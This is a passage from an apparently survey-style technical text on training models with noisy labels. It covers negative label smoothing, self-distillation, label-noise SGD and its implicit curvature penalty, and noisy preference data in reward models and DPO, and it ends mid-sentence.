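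Negative smoothing has the same weakness as backward correction. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) points out that no network can reach a target above 1, so the loss has no minimum and training can become unstable. On one small dataset with 10% noise, Wei and colleagues recorded an average loss of about −62,000 at α = −1.5.

For the image experiments, they therefore also tried starting from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and reported the better of the two results. Some of the gain may come from this two-stage schedule. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, early-learning regularization reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for negative smoothing.

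### How a student can correct a label

Label smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike. Distillation gets its soft targets from another model instead:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the recorded labels.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and save its probabilities.
3. Train a second model, the student, on a mixture of the two. The teacher's probabilities get weight ξ and the recorded label gets 1 − ξ.

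Researchers first used distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same design and train on the same images. The student can still learn something new when the labels are noisy, because the teacher's probabilities can be more accurate than the labels.

In a hypothetical group of ten very similar photographs of frogs, eight are labelled "frog" and two "ship". A model's prediction for each training photograph is 60% that photograph's label and 40% the group's average label. For a frog labelled "ship", the teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, so it reproduces the wrong label. A student trained in the same way, but on the teacher's predictions alone (ξ = 1), has a target of 0.32 for that photograph instead of zero, while the group's average target for "frog" is still 0.8. The student therefore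 gives "frog" a probability of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.51, and predicts the correct label.

| Probability of "frog" | Photographs labelled "ship" | Photographs labelled "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Student | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Student's student | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Each round of distillation reduces the influence of the photograph's own label and increases the influence of the group's labels. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) derives a similar formula, in which the target after several rounds is a mixture of an example's own label, the average label of its true class and equal probabilities for all classes.

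If the teacher has memorized its labels, its prediction for each photograph depends entirely on that photograph's own label. It gives "frog" a probability of zero for the two mislabelled photographs, so the student's targets are the same as the recorded labels. Distillation then passes on every error, no matter how many rounds we run.

The student has an advantage over the teacher only within a certain range of noise rates. If a photograph's own label had 30% of the influence instead of 60%, the teacher would correct the mislabelled photographs by itself below about 29% noise, and even the student would fail above about 45%. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, prove a similar result for two-class logistic regression with ξ = 1. With one setting of the penalty, the student classifies every example correctly at noise rates between 37.5%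 and 46.1%, while the teacher gets every mislabelled one wrong.

The theorem assumes that all examples of a class are equally similar and treats the training set as the whole population, but a new photograph has no recorded label. In the frog example, the teacher would already give a new frog a probability of 0.8, and under the theorem's assumptions it would also classify new examples correctly. Correcting training labels therefore does not necessarily improve accuracy on new data.

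### Less variance and more bias

The gain on new data is easier to see in linear regression with a ridge penalty λ. Along a direction in which the training examples have singular value s, let c = λ/s². The teacher keeps a share 1/(1 + c) of the coefficient that an unpenalized fit would have. Das and Sanghavi's formulas imply that the student keeps

(1/(1 + c)) × (1 − ξc/(1 + c)).

With ξ = 1, a strong direction with c = 0.1 falls from 91% to 83%, and a weak one with c = 1 falls from 50% to 25%. Near the interpolation threshold, noise causes the largest errors in the weak directions. Shrinking them reduces variance but also removes some signal, which adds bias. The best value of ξ rises with the label noise.

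The weight ξ on the teacher's prediction can exceed 1, which gives the recorded label a negative weight. In the frog example, ξ = 1.5 raises the student's target for a mislabelled frog from 0.32 to 0.48. Negative smoothing gives the recorded label extra weight, but it addresses a different problem. It undoes the average effect of noise on all the labels, while setting ξ above 1 reduces the effect of the particular labels that happened to be wrong.

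*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves that a student with the best ξ has a lower risk than its teacher at every penalty where a small change would alter the teacher's risk. The best ξ is positive when the penalty is too weak and negative when it is too strong, in which case the student undoes some of the teacher's shrinkage.

Their formulas also cover a teacher whose penalty is vanishingly small; this teacher interpolates when γ is above 1. The table gives the risk for independent features when signal strength and noise variance are both 1.

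| γ | Teacher with almost no penalty | Best student of that teacher | Ridge regression with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 4.29 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 4.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Near the threshold, self-distillation roughly halves the peak, while a well-chosen penalty removes it. Even halving the peak requires an extreme weight ξ. As the penalty approaches zero, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions makes almost the same predictions as the teacher on the training examples, so the best ξ grows without limit to magnify the tiny difference. With any ordinary weight between 0 and 1, the student would have practically the same peak as its teacher.

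Self-distillation can therefore partly substitute for choosing a good penalty. It sometimes outperforms even the best penalty, because it shrinks weak and strong directions in different proportions. On two of the four real datasets that Dang and colleagues tested, the best student had a lower risk than ridge regression with any penalty. On the other two, one of which used features from CIFAR-10 images, it did not.

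### Gains at different noise rates

Das and Sanghavi trained linear classifiers on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-34. The table shows the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, with ξ = 1. Caltech-256 has photographs of objects in 257 classes, and Food-101 has photographs of dishes.

| Wrong labels | Caltech-256, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, similar classes | Food-101, random |
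|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

Without added noise, the student was no better or slightly worse, and its advantage grew with every increase in the noise rate. At 50% random noise on Caltech-256, setting ξ = 1.5 raised the gain to 10.0 points. With features from another network, VGG-16, the gain rose from 2.0 points at ξ = 1 to 5.9 at ξ = 3.5.

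Lukasik and colleagues trained whole networks instead of a last layer. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, a ResNet-32 student reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the same network trained on the recorded labels. Smoothing the teacher's labels raised the student's accuracy to 64.5%, and forward correction on the teacher raised it to 66.7%.

They also report gains of six to nine points from smoothing the teacher on CIFAR-10. These gains are doubtful because the reported accuracies for ordinary distillation match those for training without distillation to two decimal places on both networks. One set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

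None of these teachers had interpolated. A linear classifier on a few hundred features cannot fit tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, and the ResNet-32 had fitted fewer than a fifth of its wrong labels. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theory, but they do not test whether distillation can help after a teacher has memorized all its training labels.

### Hard labels, dataset size and repeated rounds

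In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) found that distillation helped linear classifiers with two classes mostly by replacing wrong labels. A popular alternative explanation is that the teacher's probabilities contain extra information, such as that a picture of a cat looks somewhat like a dog. They tested this by comparing students trained on the teacher's probabilities with students trained only on its most probable class, tuning the penalties for each. The two gains were usually similar, and without label noise the gain was below 0.4 percentage points.

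A teacher's most probable class can replace a wrong label only if the teacher ranks another class above it. The teacher in the frog example still ranks the wrong label first, so its hard labels would be the same as the recorded ones. Tuning the teacher's penalty probably made hard labels work so well in this study.

Self-distillation helped most on medium-sized datasets. With too few examples, the teacher's predictions don't separate wrong labels from correct ones, and with very many, the teacher already predicts well. In a test on cat and dog photographs with 40% label noise, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18, one round of self-distillation improved accuracy by about five points at medium sizes and hardly at all at large ones.

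*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled inputs. The best mixture of the teacher's and student's predictions is better than the teacher alone for almost every pair of penalties, but at a fixed penalty, more unlabelled inputs can make the mixture worse.

More rounds of self-distillation can bring a classifier closer to one trained on clean labels. Takanami and colleagues found that three rounds nearly closed the gap at 40% noise with at least ten examples per input dimension. But with very strong penalties and too few examples for the amount of scatter within each class, repeating the process indefinitely leaves the classifier guessing at random. They recommend stopping after a few rounds. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) instead derives the best way to combine the model's prediction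 with the recorded label in each round, so training continues to use the original labels.

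## Adding fresh label noise at every training step

A wrong label does lasting harm partly because it stays the same throughout training, so the network has time to memorize it. If we redraw the noise at every step instead, the network has no particular wrong label to memorize. Suppose a network sees each photo 100 times, and each time there is a 20% chance that we replace its label with a random wrong one. A photo of a frog then gets the label "frog" about 80 times and each of the nine wrong labels about twice. With fixed noise at the same rate, one frog photo in five has the same wrong label all 100 times.

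With cross-entropy, randomly flipping labels at every training step is, on average, exactly equivalent to label smoothing. In regression with a squared loss, noise with mean zero only adds a constant to the average loss, so it doesn't change the average gradient. Any benefit in this case must come from the gradient's fluctuations around its average.

### How random noise causes a steady drift

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that these fluctuations push a network towards particular exact fits. Consider a model f trained with the loss ½(f − label)². Each step picks one training example, adds +σ or −σ to its label at random, and takes a gradient step with learning rate h.

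1. Suppose the model already fits every original label exactly. Ordinary SGD stops here, because the gradient is zero for every example. With fresh noise, the gradient is ±σ × ∇f, where ∇f lists how fast the prediction changes with each parameter.
2. The covariance of this gradient noise is σ² times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training examples. At an exact fit, that average is also the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures the loss's curvature. So the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved.
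3. In a large model, the exact fits form a continuous set, like the floor of a valley. The noise pushes the parameters up the sides and the gradient pulls them back. They end up scattered around the floor, with a variance of about hσ²/2 in each direction across the valley.
4. This scatter raises the average loss by about (hσ²/4) × total curvature. The total curvature is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the average squared length of ∇f. Training slowly reduces this extra loss by moving along the floor to where the valley is wider.

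### A model with two parameters

The simplest example is the model f = uv with a single training label of 1. Every point with uv = 1 is an exact fit, and the total curvature there is u² + v². It is 16.06 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), which is the lowest value for any exact fit.

Let g be the learning rate multiplied by the difference between the noisy label and the prediction. One training step changes u to u + gv and v to v + gu. Multiplying out the squares gives

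new (u² − v²) = (1 − g²) × old (u² − v²).

Because g is squared, noise of either sign shrinks the difference between u² and v². If training starts at (u, v) = (4, 0.25), the difference falls from 15.94 towards zero while the gradient keeps uv close to 1, so the parameters drift towards (1, 1).

The drift is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of ±1, g² is about 0.0001, so the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Halving the learning rate would make the drift take four times as many steps. The model corrects errors in its prediction much faster, removing at least 2% of the error at each step.

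All of these exact fits make the same prediction, so the drift has no practical benefit here. It can improve predictions only when exact fits differ in what they predict for new examples.

### Why low curvature can favour sparse solutions

Here is a small regression problem with more features than training examples.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
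| Training example | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Training example | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training example | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New example | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | ? |

The coefficients (1 − t, t, t, t) fit the training labels exactly for any t. The minimum-norm solution has t = 0.25 and predicts 0 for the new example. If only the first feature matters, the right answer is t = 0, which predicts 1.

In ordinary linear regression, the curvature is the same for every set of coefficients, so fresh noise does not push training toward any of these fits. It therefore can't remove the double descent peak there either. But if we write each coefficient as u² − v² and train u and v, the lowest total curvature for a given set of coefficients is four times the sum of their absolute values. This is 4 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 0.25, so the drift now leads to the solution with one feature. The Lasso, a standard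 method for finding sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, uses the same sum as a penalty.

In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that training with fresh label noise can recover sparse true coefficients from arbitrarily large starting weights. They assume Gaussian features, labels that are correct before the noise is added, and true coefficients that are all 0 or 1. The number of examples must grow with the square of the number of nonzero coefficients. The theorem also requires a learning rate that falls in three stages and very large noise. With 100 features and starting weights of 1, the noise would have to be around ±10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

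Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, removed most of these restrictions. Their result requires a number of examples proportional to only κ × ln d, where d is the number of features and κ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and it holds for a constant learning rate that is sufficiently small. Plain gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 features and 500 examples, plain gradient descent loses at least 95% of the signal on average, the same as the minimum-norm solution.

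In *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) study a continuous-time version of training with finite noise. They write each coefficient as a single square, so it can't be negative, and they assume that the irrelevant features don't resemble the relevant ones too closely. Let D be hσ²/n. For independent features with variance one, training finds the relevant features if D is below about twice the smallest nonzero coefficient. If D is above about twice the largest coefficient, every coefficient shrinks to zero.

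In their simulation, four of 100 features determined the labels of 40 examples. Gradient descent and SGD failed to recover the true coefficients on their own, but both recovered them, up to random fluctuations of about 0.002, when fresh label noise was added at every step.

A matrix is simple in a similar way when it has low rank, meaning that a few patterns determine every entry. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error gradually fell to zero with the noise but stayed high without it. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that label noise has a similar advantage over mini-batch SGD for products of several matrices.

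### Proofs and experiments for larger networks

Blanc and colleagues proved that, for networks of any depth and width, an exact fit attracts the parameters only if no nearby exact fit has lower total curvature. The proof assumes a squared loss, bounded noise and a model that changes smoothly with its parameters, and it covers only a very short stretch of the drift. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that such a small movement would not affect the model's predictions.

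Damian and colleagues extended the analysis to longer runs by repeating it from a series of reference points. They proved that training gets close to a stationary point of

training loss + (hσ²/B) × R,

where B is the number of examples per step and R is about a quarter of the total curvature when the learning rate is small. At higher learning rates, R penalizes the most curved directions more heavily. The theorem requires training to start near an exact fit, and a stationary point is not necessarily the flattest fit available. Li and colleagues follow the whole path of the drift over about 1/h² steps, but only in the limit of a vanishing learning rate.

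Damian and colleagues' result also covers random flips between two classes. With a logistic loss and a 20% chance of a flip, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the original label a probability of 0.8, so the "exact fits" are the models that do this for every training example.

One experiment tested whether fresh label noise can improve a network that fits its training set exactly but generalizes poorly. It started ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from two networks that already classified every training image correctly. One had been trained by gradient descent on the full training set and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had memorized random labels before it learned the correct ones, and its test accuracy was only 48%. Ordinary SGD would stay at either fit. When each label had a 20% chance of being flipped at each step, the first network matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from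 a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as total curvature fell.

This is good evidence that fresh noise can move a network away from a poor exact fit, but not that it improves on ordinary training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did find an improvement of about 1.5% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, at flip rates from 5% to 20%. They trained without weight decay or momentum, so the gain might be smaller in a standard setup.

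The benefit can be larger when ordinary training has too little randomness. HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which average away much of the variation between steps. Adding label noise improved its results by about 15%, to the level of small-batch training. Adding Gaussian noise to the weight updates improved them by only about 2%, even at the best noise level. Gaussian noise has the same strength at all parameter values, so it does not push training towards values where label noise would be weak.

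### Learning a weak signal

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which every recorded label is correct but the inputs contain a lot of irrelevant detail. As in the transformer theorem of Zhang, Wu and colleagues, each input has a signal part and a random part, and a network can use either to fit the training labels. Here the signal is a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The random part is a different vector for each example and is perpendicular to the signal.

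Their network has two layers, and its filters square any positive response. A filter's response to a pattern therefore grows roughly exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to the number of examples that increase it times the pattern's squared length. Their simulation has 200 examples, a signal with a squared length of 4, and random vectors with a squared length of about 500. Each filter responds to the signal in only half of the examples, so the signal's growth rate is proportional to 100 × 4 = 400. Only one example increases the response to a given random vector, so its growth rate is proportional to 1 × 500 = 500. The initial response to a random vector is also typically larger, by a factor of about 11, because untrained filters tend to respond more strongly to longer vectors.

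Plain gradient descent therefore fits the labels by memorizing the random vectors. The gradients are then small, and the signal stops growing. Huang and colleagues prove that when the signal is weak enough, training loss can become as small as we like while test error stays at or above 24%.

Fresh label noise flips each label with a small probability at every training step. Suppose this probability is 10% and the network gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.9. The correct label then pushes the score up with a strength of 0.1, and a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. The correct label appears nine times as often on average, so the pushes balance and memorization cannot raise the score much further. While the scores are below this level, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones on average, and the signal keeps growing because all the examples share it.

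With the flips, the theorem gives a test error of at most

2 exp(−Cd/n²),

where C is a constant, n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in each part of the input. The bound is useful only if d is much larger than n², or 40,000 for 200 examples. In the simulation, d was only 2,000, but label noise still helped. Training loss fluctuated around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved.

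They also ran tests on images:

- **Digits.** With noise added around the edges of images of zeros and ones, random flips raised test accuracy at every combination of signal and noise strength they tried.
- **CIFAR-10.** A VGG-16 network trained on 1,000 images with noise added to their fine detail. A 20% chance of a flip at each step improved accuracy, and the gain was larger when the images were noisier.

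All of these experiments compare random label flips with plain gradient descent, so they do not show whether weight decay or early stopping would have helped as much. Training with random flips also takes more steps to reach a low test error than plain gradient descent takes to fit its training set.

### Why lower curvature may not help

Low curvature leads to good predictions only if the true rule is simple in the way that low curvature favours. If the true coefficients in the problem with four features were 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the training labels would be the same, and fresh noise would still lead to the solution with one feature. That solution would predict 1 for the new example, but the correct value would be 0, which the minimum-norm solution predicts.

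HaoChen and colleagues also note that many exact fits in their model predict badly without having especially high curvature. The measure of curvature being penalized depends on both the type of noise and the optimizer. Li and colleagues show that noise of equal strength in every direction favours a low product of the curvatures across the valley, while label noise favours a low sum. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that, with label noise, Adam penalizes the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In the model with coefficients u² − v², this should favour sparse solutions even more strongly.

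The drift takes about 1/h² steps, so it may also be too slow to matter in an ordinary training run. Blanc and colleagues suggest speeding it up by adding the curvature penalty directly to the loss.

Theory for more realistic networks is still limited. Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear network with two trainable layers, whose first-layer weights shrink under a rule much like the one for u² − v². This shrinkage moves the network out of the regime in which its weights hardly change and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They leave out label noise when they analyse the later stage, in which the weights line up with the true rule, and they leave nonlinear networks and classification to future work. The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers a nonlinear classifier, but only one with two layers, a fixed second layer and a particular activation function.

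The sparse-recovery theorems also assume that the original labels are correct. If a dataset already contains fixed wrong labels, every exact fit reproduces them, and the drift can only affect which of those fits training reaches. Fresh noise might lead to one in which the wrong labels do less harm to predictions on other inputs, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

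## Reward models and language models trained on noisy human feedback

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Datasets usually record one choice per pair, so a wrong label ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model has learned errors from its labels, this second stage can spread them to everything the language model writes.

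### How pairs train a model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.88. The training loss is the cross-entropy for the recorded choice, which is 0.13 if the label is A and 2.13 if it is B.

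Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Xu, Ye and colleagues explain in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), it puts the language model's own probabilities into the same formula, with

reward of an answer = β × log(its probability now / its probability before this training).

The constant β sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given reward. With β = 0.1, a 99% preference for A requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of about 10²⁰. Small changes to each token can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each answer has 200 tokens, raising the probability of every token in A by 12% and lowering that of every token in B by 11% is enough.

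### Mistakes, disagreement and bias

Researchers use "noise" for three different problems in preference data. Mistakes are choices the annotator would take back, such as clicking the wrong answer. Disagreement means people want different things. For example, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that offers practical help with one that offers empathy, and reasonable people could choose either. Bias is a tendency that many annotators share, such as choosing the longer answer when it is no better.

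Annotators' mistakes resemble random label flips, unlike disagreement between people, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85, and the 30% of labels that favour B correctly record what those people want. If annotators also click on the wrong answer 10% of the time, the share choosing A falls to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 66%. The labels alone cannot show whether 66% of people prefer A and annotators made no mistakes, or 70% prefer A and annotators made some.

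As with image labels, more data averages out random mistakes but not a shared bias.

### How often annotators agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing summaries agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on one validation set. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between an AI assistant's answers, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) paid 50 online workers to compare answers from the same dataset, and their choices matched the recorded ones 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

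Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that two annotators each make independent mistakes at a rate η. They then agree with probability

(1 − η)² + η².

Agreement rates of 66.9%, 63% and 56.1% would correspond to noise rates of about 21%, 25% and 33%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion, which would make the rate of mistakes lower. Shared biases have the opposite effect, because two people who both favour the longer answer agree even when they are both wrong.

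Wu also tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. After some comparisons, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify it. In 91% of 200 such trials, participants did not report the swap. This suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it does not measure how many labels are wrong, since the swap came after the choice.

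### Estimates of suspect labels

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for suspect labels in five datasets with Cleanlab, software that uses confident learning. Researchers also used this method to find errors in image test sets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
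| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flagged label is one that a model rates as unlikely to be correct, and no one checked the flagged labels by hand. The method also seems to have judged single answers instead of pairs, because the sample count is twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which is about 161,000. An excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would then be labeled "rejected", and a model given only that answer could easily flag the label even though the comparison was right.

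The percentages also have different baselines. In HH-RLHF, half of the answers are "chosen" and half are "rejected", so a model that couldn't tell them apart would disagree with about half of the labels. The 39% and 48% figures may therefore partly reflect how hard the labels are to predict. For HelpSteer, the team split helpfulness ratings into high and low. The team's published error figures imply that about 90% of the test labels are the same, so a model that always guessed that label would disagree with only about 10% of them. HelpSteer may be cleaner than HH-RLHF, but these figures do not show that it is ten times cleaner.

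A low figure can also hide systematic errors, because a method that looks for exceptions to a pattern is likely to miss errors that are part of the pattern. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback affected which answer ranked first in nearly half of its examples, and was found only through a manual inspection months after release.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives a second estimate. It trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that the model scored the rejected answer higher in 25% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO gave better results with those labels reversed, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. But the reversals also made the data more consistent, as training on a teacher's hard labels does, and this could explain some of the improvement.

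### Whether these models fit every pair

Interpolation should be easy for a modern reward model. Each pair requires the model to match only one number, so by Belkin and colleagues' rule the threshold for HH-RLHF is about 161,000 parameters. A reward model with two billion parameters has about 12,000 times as many. This prediction comes from simpler models, and it describes what a reward model could fit if trained for long enough.

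The few published measurements show that models only partly fit their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model for five epochs on 8,677 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. The labels recorded which answer people preferred and how strongly, on a seven-point scale. The model predicted the exact point for 60.2% of the training pairs and 29.7% of new ones. The gap suggests that it had memorized some labels, but it was far from fitting them all.

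Developers often stop much sooner. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained their reward models for one or two epochs, and Xu and colleagues ran DPO for one. During the first epoch, each pair is new to the model, so the model cannot already have memorized its label. Stopping after one epoch is therefore a form of early stopping. The proof that early stopping helps with noisy labels covers linear classifiers, and the supporting experiments used images, so its benefit for reward models is a reasonable inference.

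A model can reach 100% training accuracy without any memorization. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a preference-training run in which training accuracy reached 100% by step 50, only about 7% of the way through one epoch. By step 100, the model ranked 98.5% of validation pairs correctly. In 88.1% of the pairs, only one of the two answers contained a block of reasoning, so the model could rank those pairs correctly by detecting that block.

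If a model ranks every training pair as recorded, the loss has no minimum, because wider reward gaps always reduce it. Wider score gaps have the same effect in an image classifier. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that their losses for graded preferences have this problem, and the rewards in their experiments kept growing until they added a penalty.

With DPO, an unlimited reward gap means that the probability of the rejected answer can fall towards zero relative to that of the chosen one. The constant β does not prevent this, because it changes only how far the probabilities move per unit of reward. If a pair's label is reversed, the model learns to avoid the better answer. The formula implies this limit, but in practice training usually stops long before reaching it.

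*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the language model to match a reward model's predictions instead of the recorded choices. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39, and widening the gap further would increase it. As with other forms of distillation, this helps only if the reward model has not memorized the same labels.

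No one seems to have published a double descent curve for reward models or DPO. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the size of the reward model raised validation accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. These are average trends from models that were not trained to fit the training labels exactly, so the results don't rule out a peak in test error.

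*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) gives a reason not to expect a double descent peak in reward models in practice. In random-feature models that had shown no peak, training for ten times as many steps produced one. This usually meant training 200 to 400 times longer than it took to reach zero training error, far longer than the one or two epochs used for reward models. To find out whether a peak exists, researchers would have to train reward models of many sizes on the same preference pairs, some with flipped labels, until the models fitted every pair.

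### Random flips

Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the preference pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two types of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion. Reversing 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller model still ranked over 61% of pairs correctly, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

The average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved at a noise rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. A smaller gap is partly what a well-trained model should produce, though Wu treats it as hidden damage. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best reward gap is 2.20. When 16.3% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 77% of the time and the best gap falls to 1.21, but A still ranks above B.

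To see whether the flips affected the choice of answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the noise rate rose, and vanished at 50%. Scores from the reward model trained on pure noise also correlated more strongly with answer length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

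Duan and colleagues tested random label flips on 40,000 pairs from another dataset. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, which makes it harder for the model to fit odd details of the training pairs. At a noise rate of 40%, it beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training by up to 16.7% and did about as well as ordinary training did at 10% to 20%.

### Flips that follow a pattern

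*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on answer length. The experiments used HH-RLHF and a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by DPO and by two methods designed to be more robust, Dr. DPO and GAPO.

| Pairs flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
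|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the pairs by length harmed DPO more than flipping 40% at random. With 40% flipped by length, Dr. DPO did worse than guessing, which suggests it had learned the wrong rule. DPO's results do not fall steadily as more pairs are flipped, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

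Xu and colleagues also made the flips depend on content. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from features such as length and how predictable the text was, then reversed every pair whose probability exceeded a cutoff. One of their two datasets was HH_Golden, where the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources and are therefore easy to tell apart. Without flips, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO ranked 98.9% of new HH_Golden pairs correctly. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training pairs flipped, accuracy fell to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%.

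These figures are close to 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, as we would expect if the model had learned the flipping rule and applied it to new pairs. Because the features determined the flips, the model could learn the rule without memorizing any individual pair, so training for a single epoch does not protect against this type of noise.

A model's accuracy on preference pairs is only a rough guide to the quality of the text it writes. On UltraFeedback, the accuracy of DPO fell from 68.2% to 51.9% as the share of flipped pairs rose from 0% to 40%. But its win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by another language model, fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

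Wu reversed the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This is hard to explain, because the label of a close pair is almost random in the Bradley–Terry model, so reversing it should change little. Wu found the same result in both types of reward model, but it needs an explanation before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

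### Robust versions of DPO

Two common changes to DPO assume that every pair has the same flip probability η. For a given pair, let L be the DPO loss for the recorded order and L′ the loss for the opposite order. Conservative DPO, described in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025), uses

(1 − η)L + ηL′.

This is label smoothing with two classes, and it is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − η. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers, instead uses

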